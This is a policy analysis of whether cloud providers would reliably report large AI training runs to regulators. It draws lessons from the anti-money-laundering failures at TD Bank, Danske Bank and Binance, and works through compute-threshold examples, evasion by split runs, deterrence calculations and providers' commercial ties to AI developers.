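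The Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on this exception has to know who its customer is and what the customer is doing with the chips. The bureau presents the rule as a restriction on overseas data centres, whereas the 2024 proposal was about US providers.

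The November rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) shows that the Diffusion Rule would also have required cloud providers, in some cases, to find out whether a customer intended to export the model it had trained, and to apply for a licence if necessary.

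Congress has considered stricter and milder approaches. A House bill of July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would instead allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said it would give companies the legal clarity to report. Much as the law protects banks that file suspicious activity reports (SARs), this might help a provider that wants to report but worries about being sued, though it would not require any provider to report.

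Other laws put the duty on the AI developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. Executive Order 14110 called for reports from cloud providers and also required developers to report on their largest models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | What they must do |
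| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 proposal, customer identification | Not in force | US cloud provider | Verify foreign customers and keep identity records |
| 2024 proposal, training report | Not in force; the order behind it is revoked | US cloud provider | Report large training runs by foreign customers |
| US rule on remote access | In force | Chip exporter and, in some cases, data centre operator | Check customers and obtain a licence |
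| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nobody | Providers could report voluntarily |
| EU AI Act | In force | AI developer | Notify the Commission of models above the threshold |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that some laws already require cloud providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. That duty concerns illegal content, whereas training a large model is usually lawful.

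### What a provider can see without reading customer data

The idea of borrowing know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking predates the department's proposal. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US providers check the identity of any customer using more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who match "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government. They opposed a ban on Chinese customers, partly because a cloud provider can see how much a customer is using and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has shipped.

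Their report would resemble a suspicious activity report (SAR), because the provider would have to compare the customer with a risk profile. The Commerce Department's version is closer to a currency transaction report (CTR), because it depends on a numerical threshold, which leaves a provider less room to decide that a valuable customer is harmless. But a provider can only partly count operations, so it could not apply the threshold as exactly as a bank applies one to cash.

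Egan and Heim considered total operations a practical measure because providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into operations. They wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient.

At a minimum, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use this to work out what type of job a customer is running and how much compute the job has used. Large training runs are recognisable because thousands of chips work on the same task for weeks and constantly exchange data. Chips that answer users' questions tend to work in smaller groups, and their workload rises and falls with demand.

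Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. The paper also lists evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer might disguise one type of job as another.

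Both papers recommend going further than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Heim and colleagues recommend that US providers also record and validate domestic customers' use of compute at frontier scale. They would also cover AI companies that train in their own data centres, so that a company could not avoid the rules by classing its training as internal use. The Commerce Department's proposal would miss a US company training its own model on its own chips, because there would be no foreign customer to report.

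A useful compute record would therefore need to list the verified customer and its owners, the chip model, the number of chips and the hours of use. It would also need to include the technical data the provider used to judge the type of job, because without it nobody could review that judgement later.

### A run just over the threshold

Suppose a foreign company rents 30,000 chips for 100 days to train a model. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The chips achieve 40% of that speed on average, because they spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another. This percentage is the utilisation. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

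30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

This is about 4% above the threshold of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110. The provider knows some of the inputs much better than others.

| Input | Value | How the provider knows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 30,000 | Measures it for billing |
| Time | 100 days | Measures it for billing |
| Top speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second | Looks it up, but the speed depends on the number format the customer uses |
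| Utilisation | 40% | Estimates it from technical data or asks the customer |
| Type of job | Training a single model | Infers it from the pattern of use |

The bill would show 72 million chip-hours, and the customer would quickly dispute that figure if it were too high. Customers are not billed for utilisation, so an error there could go unnoticed, and even a small one could keep the run from being reported. The same run stays under the threshold at any utilisation below about 38.6%. A provider that assumed 38%, which is as plausible a guess as 40%, would calculate 9.8 × 10^25 operations and file no report.

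A regulator could remove most of this discretion by fixing the utilisation that providers must assume. At 40%, the threshold for this chip would be about 69 million chip-hours, and anyone with a customer's bills could check whether the customer had reached it. However, providers would file some unnecessary reports on customers who used their chips inefficiently.

The run would pass 10^26 operations on its 97th day. If the provider waited until then and took the full 15 days to report, the department would hear about the run after it had ended. But because the 2024 proposal uses the words "could result", a provider that knew the customer's plans would have to report near the beginning of the run.

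This run might have gone unreported under Executive Order 14110 anyway. The order's interim test for when a provider had to report a run also required a cluster of chips with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, and 30,000 of these chips reach only 3 × 10^19. A threshold based on total operations alone, as Egan and Heim proposed, would cover it.

The November 2026 rule avoids the utilisation problem by measuring capacity. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, added up across all the chips. If the chips in the example use 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take about 11 years to complete the example run. The rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the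 training report would have, but only to those based in the listed countries.

### One run, two accounts

Suppose the company opens two accounts and rents 15,000 chips through each. The chips in each account perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the threshold, so a provider that checks accounts one at a time will report neither. Binance's customers also opened multiple accounts to stay under its withdrawal limit.

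Even if the company split the run between two accounts, a provider that knew both were training one model would have to report it, because the 2024 proposal defines a covered transaction by the model rather than the account. But the proposal's reporting section does not require providers to add up activity across related accounts, as banks must do with cash. The provider would have to notice the connection from a shared owner, payment source or internet address, all of which the identification programme would record. If the company used two shell companies with different owners on paper, the best remaining clue would be the heavy traffic between the two groups of chips, which have to exchange data to train one model.

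The company could hide the run much better by using two providers. It could train for 50 days with the first, save the half-trained model and finish with the second. Each provider would see what looked like a complete run of 5.2 × 10^25 operations, and neither would have records of the other half. Egan and Heim recognised this risk and called for providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They also asked the government to publish guidance on what competing companies may share under antitrust law.

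The government could also collect records at a lower threshold and combine them itself. If every provider submitted the identity and compute use of customers above 10^25 operations, the company would have to divide its run among at least 11 accounts to avoid being reported. With fewer accounts, it would need convincing false identities to keep the government from linking the records, which would be possible only if they named the same customer or owner. A lower threshold would also put many more ordinary developers into government files, which Egan and Heim wanted to avoid by focusing on the largest users.

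## What the cases share, and how far they speak for other firms

The table shows which of the six steps to a faithful report (made, kept, examined, judged, filed and produced on request) failed in the three financial cases and in four lapses by cloud companies. It leaves out Megaspeed because investigators have not established what happened there.

| Case | Steps that failed | Neglect or concealment | Who inside knew | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
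| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD Bank | Made, examined, judged, filed | Mostly neglect, with some misleading answers | Senior compliance staff | Apparently through investigations of its customers | About ten years |
| Danske Bank, Estonia | Made, examined, filed, produced | Both | Branch managers; head office by early 2014 | A whistleblower, then leaked records | About nine years |
| Binance | Made, kept, examined, filed, produced | Mostly concealment | Founder and chief compliance officer | FinCEN's own investigation | Six years |
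| Google, warrant data | Kept, produced | Neglect | Apparently nobody at first | Google, after prosecutors announced an inquiry | Two years from warrant to disclosure |
| Microsoft, security logs | Kept | Accident | Engineers, within three days | Microsoft's notices to customers | About a month |
| Amazon, sanctions reports | Filed | Apparently neglect | Not known | Amazon disclosed it | Not known |
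| Microsoft, Russian sales | Made, examined | Concealment by local staff, neglect elsewhere | Local employees | Microsoft's own review | Nearly seven years |

In all three financial cases, people inside the firm knew about the main problem years before the government acted. TD's compliance staff could not get the money to fix it, Danske's branch managers were earning profits from it, and Binance's founder had approved it. In most of the cloud cases, by contrast, nobody stood to gain from the lapse. The exception was Microsoft's Russian subsidiary, where staff hid customers' names to make sales.

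Neglect and concealment are harder to separate than the table suggests, because a firm that has neglected its monitoring has a reason to give reassuring answers when asked about it. TD told examiners that scenarios it had shelved were in development, and Danske promised a US bank that it would introduce monitoring software after it had cancelled the project to do so. In both cases the false or misleading answer came after a decision to save money.

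Routine checks did little to expose these failures. Estonian inspectors identified Danske's main problem in 2007, but the business continued for another eight years. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found a similar pattern in all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were not the main detectors. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

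### How common are such failures?

TD Bank, Danske Bank and Binance are well known because they failed on a huge scale, so their cases cannot show how often firms fail. Enforcement cases alone overstate the share of firms that fail, because a bank that files its reports properly makes no news. They also leave out failures that nobody has discovered, which leads to an underestimate. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

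Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many firms there are. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the programme rules, estimates that 368,760 businesses must run an anti-money-laundering programme. About 83% of them are agents of money services businesses, such as shops that send transfers on behalf of a larger company. Figures on reports and penalties come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which covers the twelve months to September 2025. Figures on bank examinations come from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An article by the law firm WilmerHale, *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising The AML Program Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), estimates how many cases other US authorities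 concluded.

| Measure | Number | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses that must run a programme | 368,760 | 2026 estimate |
| Banks and credit unions among them | 8,988 | 2026 estimate |
| Suspicious activity reports (SARs) | 4.8 million | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Currency transaction reports (CTRs) | 21.5 million | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Supervised banks cited for a violation | About 23% a year | Fiscal years 2015–2018 |
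| Penalties by FinCEN | 3 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Actions by other US authorities | About 35 | Calendar year 2025 |

FinCEN's three penalties went to TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a card club in California. That is about one penalty for every 123,000 businesses. WilmerHale counts two FinCEN actions in calendar year 2025. Adding those of other authorities brings the total to about 37. Even if each had concerned a different bank, they would have affected only about 0.4% of banks and credit unions.

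Examiners find fault with banks far more often than regulators publicly penalise them. Federal banking agencies examine each bank every 12 to 18 months, and each year they cited nearly a quarter of the banks they supervise. Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's programme, so most were presumably smaller matters. The citation rate is therefore much too high as an estimate of serious failure, and the rate of public penalties is probably too low. The examination figures are at least eight years old.

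Both rates leave out failures that examiners overlook, as they apparently did with TD's coverage gap for years. They also leave out firms that never registered. FinCEN counted 24,856 active money services businesses that had registered in their own right, so its count would have left out Binance while the exchange was serving more than a million Americans.

FinCEN, the agency in charge of the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), has not tried to estimate how many covered businesses fail to comply fully with the current rules, so it has offered no official failure rate to compare with the famous cases. To estimate what its proposal would cost, it assumed that every covered business already complies fully, which is a common simplification in such studies.

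The overall rate is the wrong comparison for large firms. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), the ten businesses that filed the most SARs accounted for about 45% of the total, an average of roughly 210,000 reports each. The other filers, about 335,000 of them, averaged about eight. If one of the top ten stopped monitoring most of its transactions, investigators would lose more information than if thousands of small firms did.

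Serious penalties are also much more common among the largest banks. *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2024) lists five other global banks that US authorities had fined over illicit money: JPMorgan Chase, HSBC, Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon. Only a few dozen banks in the world are of comparable size, so these five and TD are a substantial share. Authorities may look harder at such banks, and a bank with more customers has more opportunities to fail, but both explanations would also apply to the 25 or so core US cloud providers. Large banks are therefore a better guide to how these providers might behave than the average business subject to the BSA.

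### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Researchers have measured hidden misconduct more carefully in corporate accounting. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a natural experiment. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After the scandal at Enron, an energy company, broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old problems. Journalists and investors betting on falling share prices also looked for similar frauds at other companies.

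The researchers compared how often frauds that had begun before December 2001 came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. They made two assumptions. One was that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than anyone else. The other was that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. It follows that:

detection rate at other companies = share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of Andersen's former clients with an exposed fraud

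For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and at 3% of Andersen's former clients, the other companies' detection rate would be one in three. The researchers' best estimate is also one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or the risk of fraud from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since some fraud must have escaped even this scrutiny. If so, the true detection rate was below one in three, which is why the researchers call their estimate an upper bound.

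The results also depend on what counts as misconduct. The estimated detection rate was 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered and 52% for cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action. In an average year, 41% of companies had misstated accounts, excluding simple clerical errors. Bank examinations similarly find many violations and far fewer serious failures. The frauds are also alleged, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

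The one-in-three figure may not hold for reporting duties. When a company overstates its profits, shareholders lose money once the truth comes out, and lawyers compete to sue on their behalf. A missing SAR has no obvious victim, and outsiders cannot notice that it is missing because SARs are secret, which suggests a lower detection rate. On the other hand, government examiners check banks' compliance with the BSA more often than they inspect the accounts of ordinary public companies. Examiners probably catch more than a third of the errors they can see in a bank's files, such as late reports, but fewer of the coverage gaps, which leave no alerts to review.

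More direct evidence comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data on inspections and on the number and quality of banks' reports. It compares changes in reporting at banks that were inspected with changes at banks that were not. After an inspection, banks filed more reports, especially if the authority then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

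The Italian finding is important because it concerns ordinary banks. If an inspection leads a bank to file more useful reports, the bank was probably failing to file some before. The Italian authorities may have chosen to inspect banks they already had doubts about, so the finding may not apply to every bank. But it suggests that under-reporting extends well beyond the few firms that make headlines.

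### Why banks also report too much

Many critics of the system have the opposite complaint, that banks overwhelm investigators with useless reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) offered the first formal explanation. In its model, a bank receives a high or low signal of whether a transaction is money laundering, then decides whether to report it. The signal is right more often than not but never certain. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that the government later proves was laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

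A simple example shows what follows. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. After a high signal, the chance of laundering is 8.3%. After a low signal, it is about 0.11%. Suppose also that a report costs $500 to prepare and that the government would uncover 10% of unreported laundering. The bank will report whenever

chance of laundering × 10% × fine > $500

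With a fine above $60,000, it will report transactions with a high signal, which is what the government wants. But with a fine above about $4.5 million, it will report those with a low signal too. At that point it reports everything, and only 1% of the reported transactions are laundering, the same as among all transactions. Investigators have learned nothing. (In the full model the government also adjusts its own effort after it sees the reports, whereas this example holds that effort fixed.)

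Takáts's argument depends on a bank being unable to explain in a short report how strongly it suspects a transaction, and on nobody being able to reconstruct later what the bank knew at the time. Neither problem arises with CTRs, which require no judgement. Takáts suggests lower fines for missed SARs and perhaps a fee for each report, so that banks would bear some of the cost of useless reports.

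He found that US data fitted the model. Fines had risen in the decade before 2006 and banks were filing more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Other changes in law enforcement after the September 11 attacks could also explain the fall. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, similarly found that reports increased and their quality declined in most of the countries they compared. The Netherlands avoided the problem, so over-reporting is not inevitable.

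In the model, banks are honest informants who are merely afraid of fines. That describes Binance and Danske's Estonian branch poorly, and it does not quite fit TD either. Takáts recognises that a bank would not monitor at all if there were no fines, but TD did not monitor most of its transactions even after paying a penalty in 2013.

A single bank can also report too much and too little at once. Staff who fear criticism may file a SAR on every doubtful alert, while the bank's software never examines whole categories of payments. Danske's Estonian branch filed many reports by local standards but covered only a small fraction of its non-resident customers. So the rise in SARs from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025 is weak evidence of how many are missing.

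### How much investigators use the reports

Defenders and critics of the system can both cite impressive statistics because they measure different things. Defenders measure the share of investigations that involved a report. According to FinCEN, the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators searched BSA data in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, at least one report concerned the main suspect. Of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's active investigations into complex financial crime, 38.8% had links to SARs or CTRs.

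Critics judge the system by how many of its reports anyone uses. In 2020, sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most SARs. GAO later found that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5.4% of the CTRs that businesses filed from 2014 to 2023. According to FinCEN, suspects from five major FBI programmes appeared in about 20,100 SARs in 2025, equal to 0.4% of the year's total, and in less than 0.1% of CTRs. Total use is higher, because the FBI has other programmes and 464 agencies can search the database.

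Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases began with a BSA report. FinCEN breaks that group down by kind of report, and its percentages imply that SARs started about 10.4% of all new cases and CTRs about 1.1%. In an article critical of the system, the Cato Institute (2026) gives these shares as 11.7% and 9.2%, but the first is the share for all BSA reports, and the second is the CTR share of only the cases that began with a BSA report. CTRs therefore look even less useful as a source of new cases than the article's figure implies.

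A report that nobody reads today can still matter later. If police start to investigate someone in 2028, a search may turn up a SAR from 2025 that nobody could have picked out as useful when it was filed. Low use therefore doesn't prove that most reports are worthless, but it does undermine the idea that more reports always help. About 1,400 users of the database answered a FinCEN survey in 2025, and 91% said the information was valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low, and people who find the data useful may have been more likely to reply.

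### The cost to privacy, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Every report puts someone's financial affairs in a government database. Banks file CTRs even when they suspect nothing, and customers cannot correct a mistaken SAR because SARs are secret. Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was once falsely reported for money laundering. According to Morrison Foerster, regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that they may ask customers about a suspicious transaction as long as they do not reveal a SAR, so some innocent people may now be able to explain.

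Reporting duties can also lead banks to turn customers away. FinCEN notes that about 5.6 million US households had no bank account in 2023 and treats this as an upper bound on the number that badly designed compliance programmes might exclude. It also estimates that reporting and record-keeping cost all covered businesses a total of more than $6 billion a year.

Since 2025 the US government has tried to reduce these burdens. In March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring US companies to tell it who owned them, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. It has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes the agency's latest proposal on customer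 due diligence. It would write into the rules an existing exemption that lets banks avoid identifying a company's owners again each time the company opens a new account. It would also specify what banks must find out about each owner.

Because of the first of these changes, investigators can't use a government register of company owners to check what a bank recorded about a shell company. They depend more on the bank's own file, and Danske's files on such companies were often wrong or incomplete.

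The larger reform is the proposed programme rule of April 2026, which would let banks shift staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. The plan to limit enforcement against banks to "significant or systemic" failures is a smaller change than it sounds. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau took civil action only over failures that were either egregious or both pervasive and systemic.

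If banks worry less about isolated mistakes, they should file fewer defensive reports, as Takáts's model predicts. But allowing banks to pay less attention to low-risk activity could also give them an excuse for gaps in coverage, like TD's unsupported claim that it had rated ACH transfers as low risk. The proposed rule would help by requiring banks to document their risk assessments and update them promptly when risks change significantly. How much it helps will depend largely on whether examiners compare those assessments with what the monitoring software actually covers.

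### When a penalty is large enough to deter

A firm that thinks only about money will neglect its duties if the savings exceed the penalty it expects to pay. To deter it, the government needs

chance of detection × penalty > annual saving × years of neglect

TD paid about $3.1 billion in penalties. If a bank neglected its duties for ten years and had a one-in-three chance of being caught and paying the same amount, its expected penalty would be about $1.03 billion. That would deter the bank only if neglect saved it less than about $103 million a year. Both the expected penalty and this threshold change in proportion to the chance of detection.

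| Chance of detection over the ten years | Largest annual saving that the penalty deters |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $31 million |
| 24% | $74 million |
| One in three | $103 million |
| 45% | $140 million |
| Certain | $310 million |

The one-in-three figure comes from the research on corporate fraud, so it only stands in for the unknown rate at which authorities discover failures to report. The calculation also assumes that a larger saving would not bring a larger penalty, and that the bank is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. It ignores interest. If the bank pays at the end of the ten years and discounts future money at 5% a year, the limit falls to about $82 million.

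Some omitted costs would instead make the penalty larger. TD must also keep its assets under a cap, pay for two monitors and repair its systems, and any of these may worry a bank more than the fine. But TD's $561 million of spending on US remediation in 2026 should not all count as an extra penalty, because part of it pays for work the bank should have done years earlier.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much TD saved, but more than $103 million a year seems plausible for a bank of its size. FinCEN found that TD spent an order of magnitude less than its peers on compliance, and $103 million is less than a fifth of its remediation spending in 2026, although fixing a decade of neglect costs more than routine upkeep. If TD did save that much, even one of the largest penalties in BSA history might not have deterred the conduct.

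Binance gained revenue as well as lower costs. It made more than $1.6 billion in profit from US customers and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, so a company in its position would expect to profit unless it thought the chance of detection was at least 37%. The incentive was even stronger because US customers also helped the exchange grow elsewhere.

In practice, managers rarely make such calculations, and those who decide how much to spend on compliance seldom bear the penalties. TD's compliance executives took credit for flat budgets, while shareholders bore most of the penalty years later. Because coverage gaps are hard to detect, a bank that neglects its duties more thoroughly may also be harder to catch.

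This calculation is compatible with Takáts's argument for lower fines if regulators punish different things. A heavy fine for each missed transaction encourages staff to report everything, but a heavy fine for failing to monitor at all does not. The two failures can be hard to separate in practice because, as Takáts notes, regulators tend to judge a bank's procedures by whether it caught the transactions that later looked suspicious. Raising the chance of detection avoids some of this difficulty, and the Italian evidence suggests that inspections can raise it without producing only worthless reports.

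### Firms that offended again

Penalties do not reliably prevent further violations, and the clearest recent example is the brokerage UBS Financial Services. In December 2018 FinCEN fined it $14.5 million for failures that had lasted more than a decade. In August 2026 FinCEN fined it another $125 million. The new violations ran from January 2019, the month after the first fine, to June 2023, according to The Paypers' *UBS fined USD 125 million by US regulators for money laundering* (2026).

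The second case against UBS Financial Services rests largely on changes the firm had failed to make after the first, as Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) explains. Among other failures, the firm did not monitor more than $10 billion in foreign-currency wire transfers, according to OCCRP's *US Fines UBS Record $125M for 'Willful' Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2026). The evidence is stronger than in many civil settlements because the firm admitted both the facts and the violations in its consent order with FinCEN.

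UBS Financial Services' first fine was probably too small to matter. If a firm has a one-in-three chance of being caught and neglects its compliance programme for ten years, a $14.5 million fine deters the neglect only if it saves less than about $480,000 a year. FinCEN estimates that the average bank or credit union spends about $600,000 a year on its programme, and UBS Financial Services is far larger than average. By the same reasoning, the second fine, for four and a half years of violations, would deter neglect that saves up to about $9 million a year.

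TD is also a repeat offender, since the period covered by its guilty plea began a few months after its 2013 penalty over the Rothstein Ponzi scheme. But in the earlier case staff had ignored alerts, so TD could have fixed that problem by training its analysts and still left most of its transactions unmonitored.

Leaked documents suggest that other banks also continued to handle suspicious money after paying penalties. In 2020 ICIJ and BuzzFeed News reported on more than 2,000 leaked SARs, covering over $2 trillion in transactions. ICIJ says that all five of the global banks it names kept moving illicit cash after US authorities had fined them, though a SAR records a suspicion, not a proven crime. The leak is also limited evidence of a failure to report, because the journalists learned about the transactions from reports that banks had filed. It does show that banks can obey the duty to report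 and still profit from the customer.

This evidence does not show how often penalised firms reoffend. Calculating that rate would require following every firm that paid a penalty, including those that reformed and never made the news again. Leaving those firms out makes repeat offending look more common than it is. Closer scrutiny of penalised firms has the same effect, because it makes regulators more likely to catch a second offence than a first.

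The UBS case does show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a firm has reformed. When FinCEN imposed the first fine, it praised the firm's large investments in compliance staff and technology as a sign of "commitment and ability" to fix the problems, according to RegReport's *UBS Financial fined $14.5 million* (2018), but the next violations began within weeks.

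## Whether cloud providers would report faithfully, and how to check

A cloud provider would probably find it easier than a bank to report accurately, but it may have more to lose by reporting on its biggest customers. Some providers get much of their revenue from AI developers, and Amazon and Google own part of one developer. A government that relied on providers' reports would therefore need ways to check them. The failures at TD Bank, Danske Bank and Binance suggest which checks to use. Researchers have also recently tested several methods that depend less on the provider's records.

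### Reasons to trust the reports

A regulator would have few firms to supervise. The Commerce Department counted about 25 core US providers, compared with almost 9,000 banks and credit unions. It would also have few reports to read. The example run that just passed 10^26 operations used 72 million chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes a price of $2 per hour for an H100, and at that price the run would cost $144 million. Few customers can spend that much on a single run, so the government might receive dozens or hundreds of reports a year, whereas FinCEN receives more than 26 million. With so few reports, officials could read each one and question the customer about it.

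Providers also measure much of what they would have to report. They count chip-hours for billing, and Heim and colleagues point out that they collect data on customers and workloads for marketing, service analysis and optimisation, so several departments might notice a wrong figure. Counting chip-hours takes less judgement than deciding whether a payment looks suspicious. Cash reports take just as little judgement, though, and TD Bank still left Da Ying Sze's name off hundreds of them. A provider's usage figures are likely to be more reliable than its information on customers' identities.

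An AI developer also usually has less to hide than a money launderer. An accurate report can put a launderer in prison, whereas training a large AI model is usually legal. A developer that expects only an entry in a government file has little reason to ask its provider not to report. That would change if the government used the reports to delay training runs or demand safety tests, because a provider could then attract customers by not reporting.

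### Commercial ties between providers and AI developers

Specialist AI clouds, which rent out AI chips, depend heavily on single customers. According to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), the largest customer brought in 30% of revenue at CoreWeave and 33% at Nebius in the quarter to September 2026. Company filings refer to such customers by letter, so investors may not know who they are. By comparison, Binance's largest US customer once accounted for 12% of its trading, and Binance broke the law to keep customers of that kind.

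Microsoft is far more diversified, but OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed contracts at the end of 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026). Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* show that the backlog had grown to $678 billion by the end of June 2026, but do not give OpenAI's share.

The ties are easiest to document at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and amended it on November 2. Anthropic disclosed in the amended filing that it had promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with three cloud companies, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

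| Provider | Anthropic's minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Amazon's share of this equals about 19% of its cloud division's backlog. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. Their projected stakes are 14.7% and 13.7%, generally without votes (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*). At the offering price, the two stakes were worth over $300 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

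The loss in value of a stake this size can easily exceed a fine. If a provider failed to report the $144 million run, the maximum civil penalty under the 2024 proposal would be about $288 million. If news of a delayed model cut Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon and Google would together lose about $3 billion. But the discovery of a false report could also cut Anthropic's value, so part-ownership does not always give a provider a reason to stay silent.

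Providers have less reason to hide a training run than the size of their contracts suggests. Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, so Google and Amazon would still collect them if a report led the government to delay a run. Microsoft is slightly more at risk, because Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered. The greater risk to a provider is that a customer annoyed by a report will sign its next contract with a competitor.

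Providers that train their own models have a more direct conflict of interest. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also sells competing AI. When Google trains its own model, no customer receives a bill, so nobody outside the company would dispute a wrong count. The employees who prepare the report also answer to the same chief executive as those who train the model. Danske Bank created a similar conflict in 2014, when it let the Estonian branch's account managers assess their own customers.

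Resale can hide the final user even from an honest provider. Sean notes that Microsoft rents some of its AI chips from other companies. The chips' owner may know only that its customer is Microsoft, and each firm may assume that the other will report. If the customer were a less careful reseller than Microsoft, the owner would know as little about the final user as Binance did about its brokers' clients.

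Nobody outside the cloud provider would complain about a missing report. Customers have reason to check their bills, but they lose nothing if the provider reports too few chip-hours to the government. Their checks therefore protect mainly against overcounting, whereas a regulator would worry mainly about undercounting.

### Would a central government database solve the problem?

A government could require all providers to report to one central database, as US banks already do when they file SARs and CTRs with FinCEN. But the important failures at TD Bank, Danske and Binance came before filing, so a better database would not have produced the missing reports. TD's software never examined most transactions, Danske's branch did not know who owned many of its customers, and Binance had a policy of never reporting.

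A more ambitious database would collect the underlying records as well as the reports. If TD had sent the government every transaction, officials could have run their own software on the 14.6 billion transactions that TD's software skipped. They would not have needed TD to examine transactions, judge alerts and file reports. But they would still have needed TD to record the right information, and Sze's name would still have been missing. The government would also have gained a complete record of millions of people's finances, and states use deputies partly to avoid collecting such records.

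For AI training, such a database could be much less intrusive. Providers could send only the identity and daily chip-hours of their largest customers, without any of the customers' data or code. The best argument for a central database is that combining these records could expose a training run split between two providers.

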